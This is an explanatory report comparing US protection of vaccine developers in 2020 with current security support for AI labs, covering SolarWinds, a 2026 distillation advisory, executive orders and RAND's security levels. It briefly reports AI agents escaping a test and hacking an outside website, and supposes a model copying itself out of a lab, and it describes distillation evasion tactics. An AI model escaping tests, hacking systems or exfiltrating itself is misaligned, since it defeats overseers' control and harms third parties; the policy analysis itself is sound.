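The security effort had no comparison group, unlike a vaccine trial, in which some volunteers get a placebo. CISA offered help to every company it considered important, and each company decided whether to accept. Companies that accepted quickly may already have had better security teams, in which case they would have suffered fewer break-ins even if the help was useless. The help could also look less effective than it was, because the agencies gave the most help to prominent companies that hackers were more likely to target.

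Foreign companies would not make a good comparison group either. They had different attackers and national agencies, and some had help from their own governments. Microsoft's report covered companies in five countries but did not break down successful attacks by country.

CISA could have learned more about whether its help worked by choosing at random which companies to approach first. It could not sign them all up at once, so a random order would only have changed how long each one waited. But officials had a good reason to start with the most important companies, and a few dozen would probably have been too few to show a clear difference between those helped earlier and later.

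### Krebs's claim about health care

Chris Krebs has claimed that health care fixed critical flaws faster than any other sector. This would be better evidence than the adoption figures, because it describes what organisations did after CISA told them about a problem. CISA could also make the comparison, because its scans showed how quickly organisations in many sectors installed fixes.

But health care includes so many hospitals that the sector could come first even if small vaccine suppliers were slow. CISA could also measure only the organisations that had signed up, and those that joined during the pandemic may have been unusually keen to fix things. News of ransomware attacks on other hospitals would also have encouraged hospitals to hurry, even without a report from CISA.

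A speed ranking also leaves out how many flaws each organization had to begin with. A hospital that took ten days to fix each of 50 critical flaws would rank above a bank that took 20 days to fix each of two, even though the hospital may have been in much more danger.

Krebs's claim is believable, although he ran CISA for most of 2020 and had an interest in its reputation. Faster patching very likely prevented some break-ins, but it would have done little against the Russian group that Microsoft caught guessing passwords that autumn.

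### How much could scanning help?

An invented example gives a sense of how much scanning more companies might help. Suppose that 100 companies matter to the vaccines. Each unscanned company has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach during the programme, and scanning cuts this to 0.5 percent. Suppose also that the breaches are independent, so a breach at one company doesn't change the chance of a breach at another.

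The easiest way to find the chance of at least one breach is to start with the chance that every company escapes. An unscanned company escapes with probability 0.99 and a scanned one with probability 0.995. Because the breaches are independent, these probabilities can be multiplied together:

With 5 companies scanned: 1 − (0.99^95 × 0.995^5) = 1 − 0.375, or about 62 percent

With 62 companies scanned: 1 − (0.99^38 × 0.995^62) = 1 − 0.500, or about 50 percent

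The number 62 appears in both lines by coincidence. The table also includes the two extreme cases, in which CISA scans nobody or everybody.

| Companies scanned | Average number of breaches | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 62 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 39% |

Raising coverage from 5 to 62 companies lowers the chance that hackers get into at least one company by about 12 percentage points. That is a worthwhile gain from a cheap service, but the odds of a breach are still even. The result depends heavily on the assumption that scanning halves the risk. If scanning made no difference, the chance would stay at 63 percent however many companies joined.

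The example also shows why a clean record is weak evidence. The chance of no breaches is 38 percent with 5 companies scanned and 50 percent with 62, so a clean record is only about 1.3 times as likely with the wider coverage. Someone who knew only that there were no breaches would have little idea how many companies CISA had scanned, let alone whether the scans had helped.

Real breaches are not independent, because companies often share software and suppliers. In the most extreme case, all 100 unscanned companies depend on one program that hackers have a 1 percent chance of compromising. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 percent instead of 63 percent, but any breach hits all 100 companies at once. Scanning for known flaws would not help if the hackers had tampered with the program in a way nobody had discovered, and Russian intelligence was doing something very similar in 2020.

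### Russian spies inside the agencies

US officials discovered the SolarWinds operation in December 2020. By then the SVR, the Russian service behind APT29, had been inside US government networks for months, including at least part of the time when the government was advising vaccine companies on how to keep the same hackers out.

The hackers got in through SolarWinds, a Texas company. Many federal agencies used its Orion software to monitor and manage their computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) dates the break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019. The hackers then hid malicious code in Orion updates, which customers installed because they trusted the company. Wales told a Senate committee in *Prevention, Response, and Recovery* (2021) that the code reached thousands of organisations. The hackers went on to take data or move through the network at nine federal agencies.

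Much of the standard advice to vaccine companies would not have stopped this attack. CISA had been telling everyone to install updates quickly, but here the update contained the malicious code. Cyber Hygiene checked for known weaknesses, and nobody yet knew about this one.

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was among the victims. The hackers got into the email accounts of its acting secretary, Chad Wolf, and of cybersecurity staff whose jobs included hunting foreign threats (Suderman, 2021, *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails*). A private company discovered the operation, which Einstein, CISA's detection system for federal networks, had missed. Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, told Congress that Einstein's ten-year-old technology had "grown somewhat stale".

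This was a particular worry for the companies CISA was helping, because an agency's files become more useful to spies as it learns more about a company's weak points. Hackers could, for instance, use an email about a vaccine supplier's unpatched server to work out where to attack. There is no public evidence that the SVR found anything like this. But according to people involved in the investigation, the hackers did take information about the US response to COVID-19 (Menn and Bing, 2021, *Hackers in SolarWinds breach stole data on US sanctions policy, intelligence probes*). It is unclear whether that included anything about vaccine companies.

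A full answer may be impossible. GAO reported that agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Sharing information between agencies was also often slow and difficult.

The government missed the operation partly because the SVR was "lost in the noise", Krebs told the House committee. Another Russian service, the FSB, was noisily searching for out-of-date VPNs in many sectors, and CISA was also chasing Iranian hackers and ransomware gangs. Suderman reported that the hackers were also harder to detect because they used American hosting services, including Amazon's, and the law limits how far US intelligence agencies can monitor computers inside the country. Overwatch relied on those agencies' intelligence, so it probably had the same blind spot.

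The government responded quickly once it knew. On 13 December CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected software or take it offline. Wales said that every agency that had reported using the software complied within 72 hours. Luczynski told The Verge that the task force's contacts also helped at vaccine companies, because people already knew whom to call.

SolarWinds is strong evidence that the government could not reliably detect the most skilled spies, even in its own networks. Its help for vaccine companies could still have been useful, because most of the publicly known attacks on vaccine research were much simpler. The hackers guessed passwords, sent fake emails or exploited flaws that already had fixes, and a company could defend itself against all of these with the kind of basic help CISA was offering.

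### Did secrecy matter?

The harm from any theft depends on what the hackers took and what they could do with it. Anthony Fauci thought hackers would gain little by stealing trial results that journals would soon publish, but Keith Alexander wanted to keep the vaccine's manufacturing method secret. Several current and former senior officials told CyberScoop that Fauci had the wrong attitude.

Fauci and Alexander were mostly talking about different information. A journal article reports how well a vaccine worked and what side effects it had, but not how to make hundreds of millions of identical doses. For an mRNA vaccine, that means wrapping fragile genetic material in tiny particles of fat without damaging it. Manufacturers have to learn much of this by trial and error, so a rival with stolen production records could avoid some expensive mistakes.

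The hackers' choice of targets supports Alexander's view. In early 2021 Corman told The Parallax that CISA was seeing evidence of cyberattacks "to steal vaccine-manufacturing data". Journals were going to publish the trial results, so hackers who wanted only those didn't need to steal them.

The two men also cared about different harms. Alexander's concern was economic, and he said that hackers were stealing "the future of the economic wealth of this country". Fauci ran a public research institute during a pandemic, and a vaccine works just as well after its research is stolen. Theft might even have saved lives if another country had used the stolen method to vaccinate its people sooner. But drug companies might spend less on the next vaccine if they expected rivals to steal their methods.

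Fauci's argument is weaker for unpublished results. Someone who learned a few days early that a vaccine had succeeded could make a lot of money trading the company's shares. According to Axios, officials announcing the charges against Li and Dong said that even failed hacking attempts could slow research. An intruder who can read trial data may also be able to change or delete it, which would do far more harm than reading it early.

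## What protection do governments give AI labs now?

As of December 2026, the US government warns AI labs about foreign attempts to copy their models and has promised to share intelligence with them. It has not announced anything like the 2020 effort, when agencies worked from a list of companies and offered them continuing, hands-on help. Labs mostly protect themselves, partly with staff hired from the intelligence agencies. Britain gives AI developers security advice and a free alert service, and a government institute tests their models, but it has no public programme for guarding labs either.

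The main American measures differ a lot in how much force they have:

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Government policy, made up of recommendations to agencies |
| White House memo on distillation | April 2026 | Promise to share information with labs |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | In force, but labs join its testing framework voluntarily |
| Advisory on distillation | September 2026 | Published advice that labs may ignore |
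| FRONTIER Act | 2026 | Bill, still waiting for a committee to take it up in August |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Outline of a bill |

### The September 2026 advisory

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. All three agencies had helped protect vaccine research. The advisory is the closest recent counterpart to the 2020 notices, though the agencies did not make that comparison.

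According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Since at least late 2024, they had extracted billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. They said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and had made their models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

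A company can imitate a lab's model without breaking into the lab, by sending the model a large number of questions, saving the answers and training its own model to answer in the same way. The American labs restrict access from China, so the Chinese companies allegedly used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass on requests and hide where they came from. They also went through cloud providers and through aggregators, which sell access to many models in one place. If a lab blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Some developer teams shared premium subscriptions to save money.

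Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants 10 million answers within 100 days. A single account would have to send 100,000 requests a day, which is easy to spot. If the company spreads the work over 20,000 accounts, each sends five a day and looks like a light user. A lab then has to find something the accounts have in common, such as similar prompts or the same network. This is harder if the company also splits the accounts among several labs, because each lab sees only the accounts on its own service.

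The agencies recommended three things:

- Labs should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.
- Labs should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
- Labs, cloud providers and aggregators should share intelligence, so that they can recognise a campaign spread across all of them.

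The advice to alter answers is the most unusual. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies wanted labs to alter answers only when they were highly confident that a request was malicious, and without telling the user. That level of confidence is hard to reach because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 distillers and about 5,000 honest customers, so roughly 85 percent of the people getting worse answers will be honest. For distillers to make up 90 percent of the flagged accounts, the lab could wrongly flag only about 0.01 percent of honest customers.

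Some honest customers also behave much like distillers. In testimony to a Senate committee in April, Toner (2026) pointed out that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, and that Google makes its lighter Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Altered answers may not fool the Chinese companies for long either, since the agencies said that these companies already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures.

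The advisory is far more specific than the notice of May 2020, in which the FBI and CISA named China but no hackers, companies or tools. It lists which American models each Chinese company had used, and often for what. However, some details are hard to reconcile. DeepSeek supposedly took data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Three of the 12, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period. DeepSeek had also released R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list came out. It later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of this. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use.

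These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which the labs have made too. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for large distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The labs have a commercial interest, but they can also see the accounts involved.

An article in Just Security gives one reason why security agencies should care about customers who break a company's terms of use to copy a model's abilities. Those abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services, which would matter to the government even if the labs lost no money. In 2020, by contrast, officials mostly worried about losing time in a pandemic or losing an economic advantage. The issue is awkward for the labs, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S.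 AI models* noted, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission.

### Promises to share intelligence

The NSA has been warning AI companies since at least spring 2023. General Paul Nakasone, then its director, told Congress that the agency had told a number of American companies "very clearly" that adversaries would target their technology, according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023). That September he announced an AI Security Center inside the NSA to bring together its work on protecting AI systems. In April 2024 the centre and its partners, including CISA and the NCSC, published advice on deploying AI securely. Much of the advice was for organisations that run AI systems made by others, but it also covered protecting model weights.

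The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, went further by recommending that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. That work would be fairly close to what the Security and Assurance team did for vaccine makers. But the plan did not say which labs would get help, what the help would consist of or who would pay for it.

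The plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by Homeland Security. Many industries have such a centre, where companies pool warnings about attacks. This one was meant to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, so protecting labs was not its main purpose. The labs also have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In September 2026 the agencies were still asking companies to "establish" the sharing of intelligence between organisations, so they evidently did not think these arrangements were enough to deal with distillation.

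In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who advises the US president on science and technology, said that foreign groups, most of them in China, were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale (WYSU, 2026). His memo promised that the government would share information about the campaigns with AI companies and help them coordinate against the distillers, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, welcomed the commitment but doubted that it would frighten any Chinese lab.

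The September advisory suggests that the government kept at least part of this promise. In it, the agencies gave details of campaigns across four companies' models that a single lab could not have seen from its own customers alone. It is not clear how much more they told the labs in private.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its opening section makes it US policy to "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries" and to work with private companies to harden their systems and the government's (Federal Register, 2026). AI labs would benefit from this policy.

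The executive order's best-known instructions are about things other than protecting AI labs. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government's own national security, military and civilian systems come first. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, highlight three further measures: a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, better access to AI defence tools for state and local authorities, and tougher enforcement against people who use AI to hack. They describe the clearinghouse as a way to protect government systems and critical infrastructure. It might also help labs, but in the same way it would help everyone else.

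The part of the order that deals directly with labs sets up a voluntary framework for them to give the government early access to new models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design it, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The White House finished it in August but had not published it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The NSA has a key role in the testing, and its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

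Agencies that test a lab's models could learn a lot about how the lab protects those models, and might offer advice. But a lab that joins the framework lets officials examine its product, whereas a vaccine company that signed up for Cyber Hygiene was asking CISA to find holes in its network. A model could pass every test even if foreign hackers had already broken into the server that stores it.

### Warnings from former officials

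At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on threats to the United States on 21 July 2026, several former officials said that the intelligence agencies were doing too little to protect AI companies from spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under President George W. Bush, said that a Chinese intelligence officer choosing targets today would look at the companies that build frontier models. Spies will always want government secrets, he said, but much of what they want is now outside government. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, attributed the slow response to the focus on counterterrorism after 2001, which drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms.

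Glenn Gerstell gave much the same explanation in 2020 for the NSA's inexperience with health. In both cases the agencies had organised themselves around older threats. They had almost no warning of the pandemic, but the NSA's director told Congress about the threat to AI companies three years before the hearing.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said that far more private companies were now targets, and that AI would change how agencies catch human spies as well as hackers. Seth Jones, formerly of US Special Operations Command, said that many individual states were also poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

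None of these witnesses still worked in government, so they may not have known about recent classified work with the labs. Their reported remarks also included no count of thefts. But Defense One found a gap that fits their argument. Recent executive orders on quantum computing required the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect that research from foreign spies. The White House has asked national security agencies to help safeguard American AI, but has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework.

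At a later hearing of the same committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, urged the government to establish "durable channels" for sharing classified threats with labs, which suggests he thought good ones did not yet exist (Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*). He also said the government often learns that a company matters only by accident, after it wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Corman ran into the same problem with small vaccine suppliers. It is less serious for the largest AI labs, which are well known, than for the young companies that supply them.

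### Labs are hiring their own spies

The Trump administration's public position is that AI companies should mostly protect themselves. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, set it out at a Washington Post event on 1 October 2026. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reports that he wanted close cooperation with industry but was wary of direct government involvement, which he feared would slow innovation. Cairncross said that once the government enters this area, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that this is difficult to reverse.

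He thought that America was significantly ahead of China, and that Chinese companies relied heavily on distillation to follow it. He therefore thought labs had to secure their systems and technology. The cooperation he described mainly involved testing models and containing them safely. His office was also running pilot programmes with the Defense Department and CISA, but these were for defence infrastructure and rural hospitals.

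Seven weeks later Cairncross was leaving the government. He had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). His successor may take a different view, so it would be unwise to treat his remarks as settled policy. His departure also leaves the labs without the official who spoke for the White House on this subject, whereas in 2020 the vaccine companies had a general whose whole job was their security.

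Labs have meanwhile been recruiting people who used to work for the government. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, but some of the appointments are public:

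- OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025 is Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Nakasone, who warned AI companies in 2023 as director of the NSA, sits on its board.
- Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt.

The labs are also changing their buildings. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separates meeting rooms for visitors from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other Meta staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

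Much of this protection is against insiders rather than hackers. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure its employees. The agencies' services in 2020 would have done little about either problem, apart from the background checks and vetting in contracts such as Moderna's.

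Unlike most software engineers, former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people and break into buildings, but they no longer receive current intelligence. Someone who left the CIA last year will not hear that a foreign agency discussed their new employer last week unless the government tells them. Hiring them also moves scarce experts out of agencies that former officials say are already behind. Only rich companies can afford to hire them, so this doesn't help the kind of small supplier that worried Corman.

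### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have recently spent more time on the harm AI models might do to other people than on the threat of spying on the labs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and software. Other labs' models were involved in further hacks over the following months. On 2 December the House Oversight Committee held a hearing about the hacks, where Democrats promised investigations and new rules once they take control of the House in January.

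Representative Maxwell Frost argued that companies whose models can break into other systems must also secure their own (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Some Republicans preferred to use existing laws first. Eric Burlison asked how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then.

The two most discussed proposals are the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, would make labs publish safety frameworks and follow them, disclose when AI is doing their research, and pay civil penalties for violations. It would also set up channels for labs to work with the government and outside researchers on security. The FRONTIER Act was further along by the summer. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*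 (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI models.

In April Mahmood (2026) gave the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party a list of recommendations for countering theft. He told the committee that China is short of capital, talent and advanced chips, and so increasingly has to compete by illegitimate means.

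Rules written to contain AI could also protect labs from spies. A lab that has to stop its agents from reaching the internet during a test will probably control its networks more tightly, which makes it harder to smuggle out model weights. But those controls wouldn't stop someone in Beijing who pays for an ordinary account through a transfer station, because that person never touches the test systems.

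### What Britain offers

Fewer organisations are involved in Britain. The NCSC gives AI developers advice, most importantly in guidelines on secure AI development that it published with CISA and agencies from many other countries in November 2023. The guidelines cover a system's whole life, from design to maintenance. In them, the NCSC warned that an attacker can copy a model by obtaining its weights or by querying it repeatedly. The второй method is distillation, which the American advisory warned about nearly three years later. In January 2025 the government added a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles for securing AI systems.

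A lab with offices in Britain can also sign up for Early Warning, the NCSC's free alert service, which works the same way for AI companies as for other businesses.

MI5 deals with spies and insiders. In 2023 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which had run the Trusted Research campaign for universities, became the National Protective Security Authority, now part of MI5. The Authority and the NCSC publish advice for technology start-ups on hostile states, including advice about investors, suppliers and new staff.

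The AI Security Institute is the body that knows the labs best. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to reflect a greater focus on crime and national security. Its researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to get past the safeguards against misuse. Labs can use the results to fix weaknesses in their models. The institute mainly studies how models behave, though, and keeping foreign hackers out of a lab's network is closer to the NCSC's job.

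There is no public evidence that the NCSC gives AI labs the kind of support it gave Oxford. If it does, it probably would not announce it, since it said little about its help for AstraZeneca in 2020.

### What is left of the 2020 effort

The three agencies that did most of the American work still exist and still publish warnings together, but some of the teams, services and legal protections from 2020 are weaker now.

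CISA was hiring in 2020, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025 as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Its Cyber Hygiene scanning service continued after the pandemic and is mostly automated, so it can still cover many networks with few people. AI labs could reasonably apply for it as part of the information technology sector. But the services that gave vaccine companies the most individual attention were architecture assessments, visits and help after a break-in, which all need experienced staff.

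The Defense Digital Service, which began the vaccine work with the NSA in March 2020, has fared worse. Nearly all of its small staff decided to resign in spring 2025. The Pentagon has other technology teams, but this was the one with experience defending vaccine developers.

Overwatch was temporary from the start. There is no sign of a public successor for AI labs, although the NSA could compare a lab's domains and addresses with its intelligence without telling anyone outside the agency. Overwatch would be easy to bring back because it depended on a list of names and on analysts who were already at work. Listing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would take minutes, but listing their data centres, contractors and cloud providers would take much longer.

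The legal protection for sharing information has become less dependable. Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse on 30 September 2025, then revived it that November for less than three months. During the lapse, companies could still share threat indicators, but without the act's protection from lawsuits and competition law, so a cautious lawyer might have told them to wait. A lab has to check the act's current expiry date before relying on it.

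The act may not suit distillation very well, even when it is in force. Congress wrote it for indicators such as the address of a hacker's server. If Anthropic wants to warn OpenAI about a group of suspicious accounts, the useful details could be customers' names, payment records and the questions they asked. Some of those customers would be innocent, and the two companies compete for their business.

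## Which parts of the 2020 effort would work for AI labs?

The intelligence warnings and the search for fragile suppliers would probably work best for AI labs. The labs cannot buy secret intelligence about foreign spies, and they depend on obscure suppliers much as Moderna and Pfizer did. Free scanning would help the labs less, because they already have capable security teams. Hardly anything the agencies offered in 2020 would stop a trusted employee from copying a model, or a customer from imitating one through distillation.

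### Calls for another Operation Warp Speed

At least two articles have called for an Operation Warp Speed for AI, but neither is mainly about guarding the labs. The more detailed one, *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), appeared in Lawfare in June, shortly after Anthropic gave a small group of organisations Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon thought this gave defenders a head start, but that hospitals, water companies and ports would waste it without government help.

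Ee and Kraprayoon proposed that the government decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. In this version of the comparison, the defensive tools are the vaccine and the labs are the drug companies that make it. They draw on how Operation Warp Speed handled production and distribution, and do not discuss its Security and Assurance team. In a November 2026 letter, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged a similar national effort to get defensive AI tools to banks, hospitals and utilities.

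Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, came closer to discussing lab security in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He mainly wanted to speed up work on AI that can automate AI research, but he included "protection from hostile foreign entities" among the government's tasks. He argued that Silicon Valley had little experience of counterespionage and would need help from Washington. He did not say what that help should be, or how the vaccine makers had been protected.

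Beau Woods of CISA's task force told The Verge in 2021 that the group's work on vaccine suppliers could be a model for other projects, though he did not mention AI. Comparing how to protect a vaccine maker with how to protect an AI lab therefore requires separate facts about each.

### How a model differs from a vaccine

A spy who copied a vaccine maker's production records in 2020 still needed a factory, scarce ingredients and months of practice to make the vaccine, but someone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, whereas RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

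The size of the weights file helps the defenders, however. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, an intruder can copy them in about four and a half hours. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, copying them takes more than 18 days, and the security team has a much better chance of noticing. Trial data and vaccine recipes are usually far too small for a traffic limit to protect them this way.

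Labs also have secrets that are more like a drugmaker's know-how, such as better ways to train a model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said these secrets can be just a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorise them and take them out of the building.

A stolen model also loses its value differently from stolen vaccine research. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo from spring 2026, Rosen and Covino estimated that China was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that is right, a Chinese company would gain about seven or eight months by stealing a model the day it was finished, but only a month or two by stealing it half a year later. By then, though, the lab would have a newer model to protect, and after that another one.

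Protection for AI labs would have no obvious end point, whereas Operation Warp Speed had a fixed target and a deadline. Hall and Packard acknowledge that some of its practices were possible only in a national emergency and may not suit normal times. For example, companies might not put up with daily calls from officials for ten years, even if they did for one.

Insiders are also a bigger problem for labs than for vaccine developers. The FBI and CISA warned vaccine researchers about them in 2020, but most of the agencies' help was meant to keep outsiders out. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a serious one. Thiergart cited a Chinese engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. She also noted that labs employ many foreigners in important technical jobs, so a rule that only American citizens could see the weights would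 be very hard to follow.

Unlike a vaccine, an AI model could also act as an insider, for example by trying to copy itself out of the lab's systems.

AI labs also face a risk from their customers. A drugmaker can sell doses without showing buyers how it makes them, but a lab earns money by letting strangers query its model, and a rival can train its own model on the answers. A lab could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

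Finally, the labs know more about security than many of the organisations CISA helped in 2020. Even basic advice was useful to the tiny maker of an mRNA ingredient, but OpenAI and Anthropic, like Pfizer, have their own security teams. They are likely to need things from the government that they can't buy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale is useful for working out what those things are. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. With the experts' help, it rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically use the method it was meant to block.

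| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Software updates and a second login check |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying the weights difficult |
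| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

Each level includes the defences from the levels before it. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. Real layers are never fully independent, because a corrupt administrator might be able to switch off several at once.

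The top of the scale is much less certain than the bottom. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It said some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

Outsiders can only estimate how secure the labs are now. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic also had at least one SL4 measure, a rule that certain machines may run only approved programs. It limited outgoing data through its network rather than its hardware.

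An SL3 rating may be slightly too high. Rosen and Covino wrote at about the same time that most frontier companies were vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, but a company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminals. The question is hard to settle because labs do not publish full security audits. Still, none of these estimates puts a lab at SL5, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that even the industry's best practices fall short of it.

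### What each 2020 service would stop

A lab at about SL3 has already done much of what CISA encouraged vaccine companies to do. The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on how the services worked in 2020 and on RAND's list of attacks.

| Service in 2020 | Ordinary hackers | Skilled state hackers | Trusted insiders | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Hygiene scans | Good | Slight | None | None |
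| Overwatch and private warnings | Some | Good, if an agency is watching the group | Slight | Slight |
| Architecture assessments | Good | Depends on the assessors | Some | None |
| Help after a break-in | Good | Some, if the copying is slow | Some | None |
| Background checks in contracts | None | Slight | Some | None |

Scanning mainly helps against one of RAND's 38 attack methods, the use of known flaws that already have fixes. SL1 includes regular updates, so a scan would mostly check work that a lab's own staff should have done. That second check would still be worthwhile, but it would not catch every careless mistake. In March 2026, Anthropic revealed information about Mythos early because someone had misconfigured its website software, which a scan for known flaws would probably have missed.

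Warnings based on secret intelligence are more valuable to a lab. If the NSA sees foreign hackers preparing a fake login page for a lab's engineers, it can tell the lab before anyone clicks on it. The staff then know where to look, though the lab's security level stays the same. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its existing voluntary threat-detection partnerships to labs and the data centres that hold their model weights. Their proposal is close to Overwatch, though they do not make that comparison. The agencies could still miss hackers, as they did in 2020 when the SolarWinds hackers went undetected for months.

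An architecture assessment could help even a strong lab if the assessors know how intelligence agencies attack. RAND includes such experience in its SL4 security level. After CISA's staff cuts in 2025, the NSA may be better placed than CISA to do these assessments.

Help after a break-in would be less useful to an AI lab than to a vaccine maker. Investigators in 2020 could get a factory running again, which was most of what the government wanted, but investigators at a lab could not take back a file once it had been copied. They might still stop a theft partway through, but only if the lab has limited outgoing traffic so that the copying takes weeks rather than hours.

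The background checks in contracts such as Moderna's are the most relevant precedent for protecting AI labs from insiders. Thiergart warned that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that dividing staff into groups that aren't allowed to share information would slow research. She wanted a new vetting system that foreign staff could pass. But vetting can't identify everyone who will later change their mind or need money. RAND's SL3 also includes software that lets engineers use the weights without being able to copy them freely, and the lab has to build that software itself.

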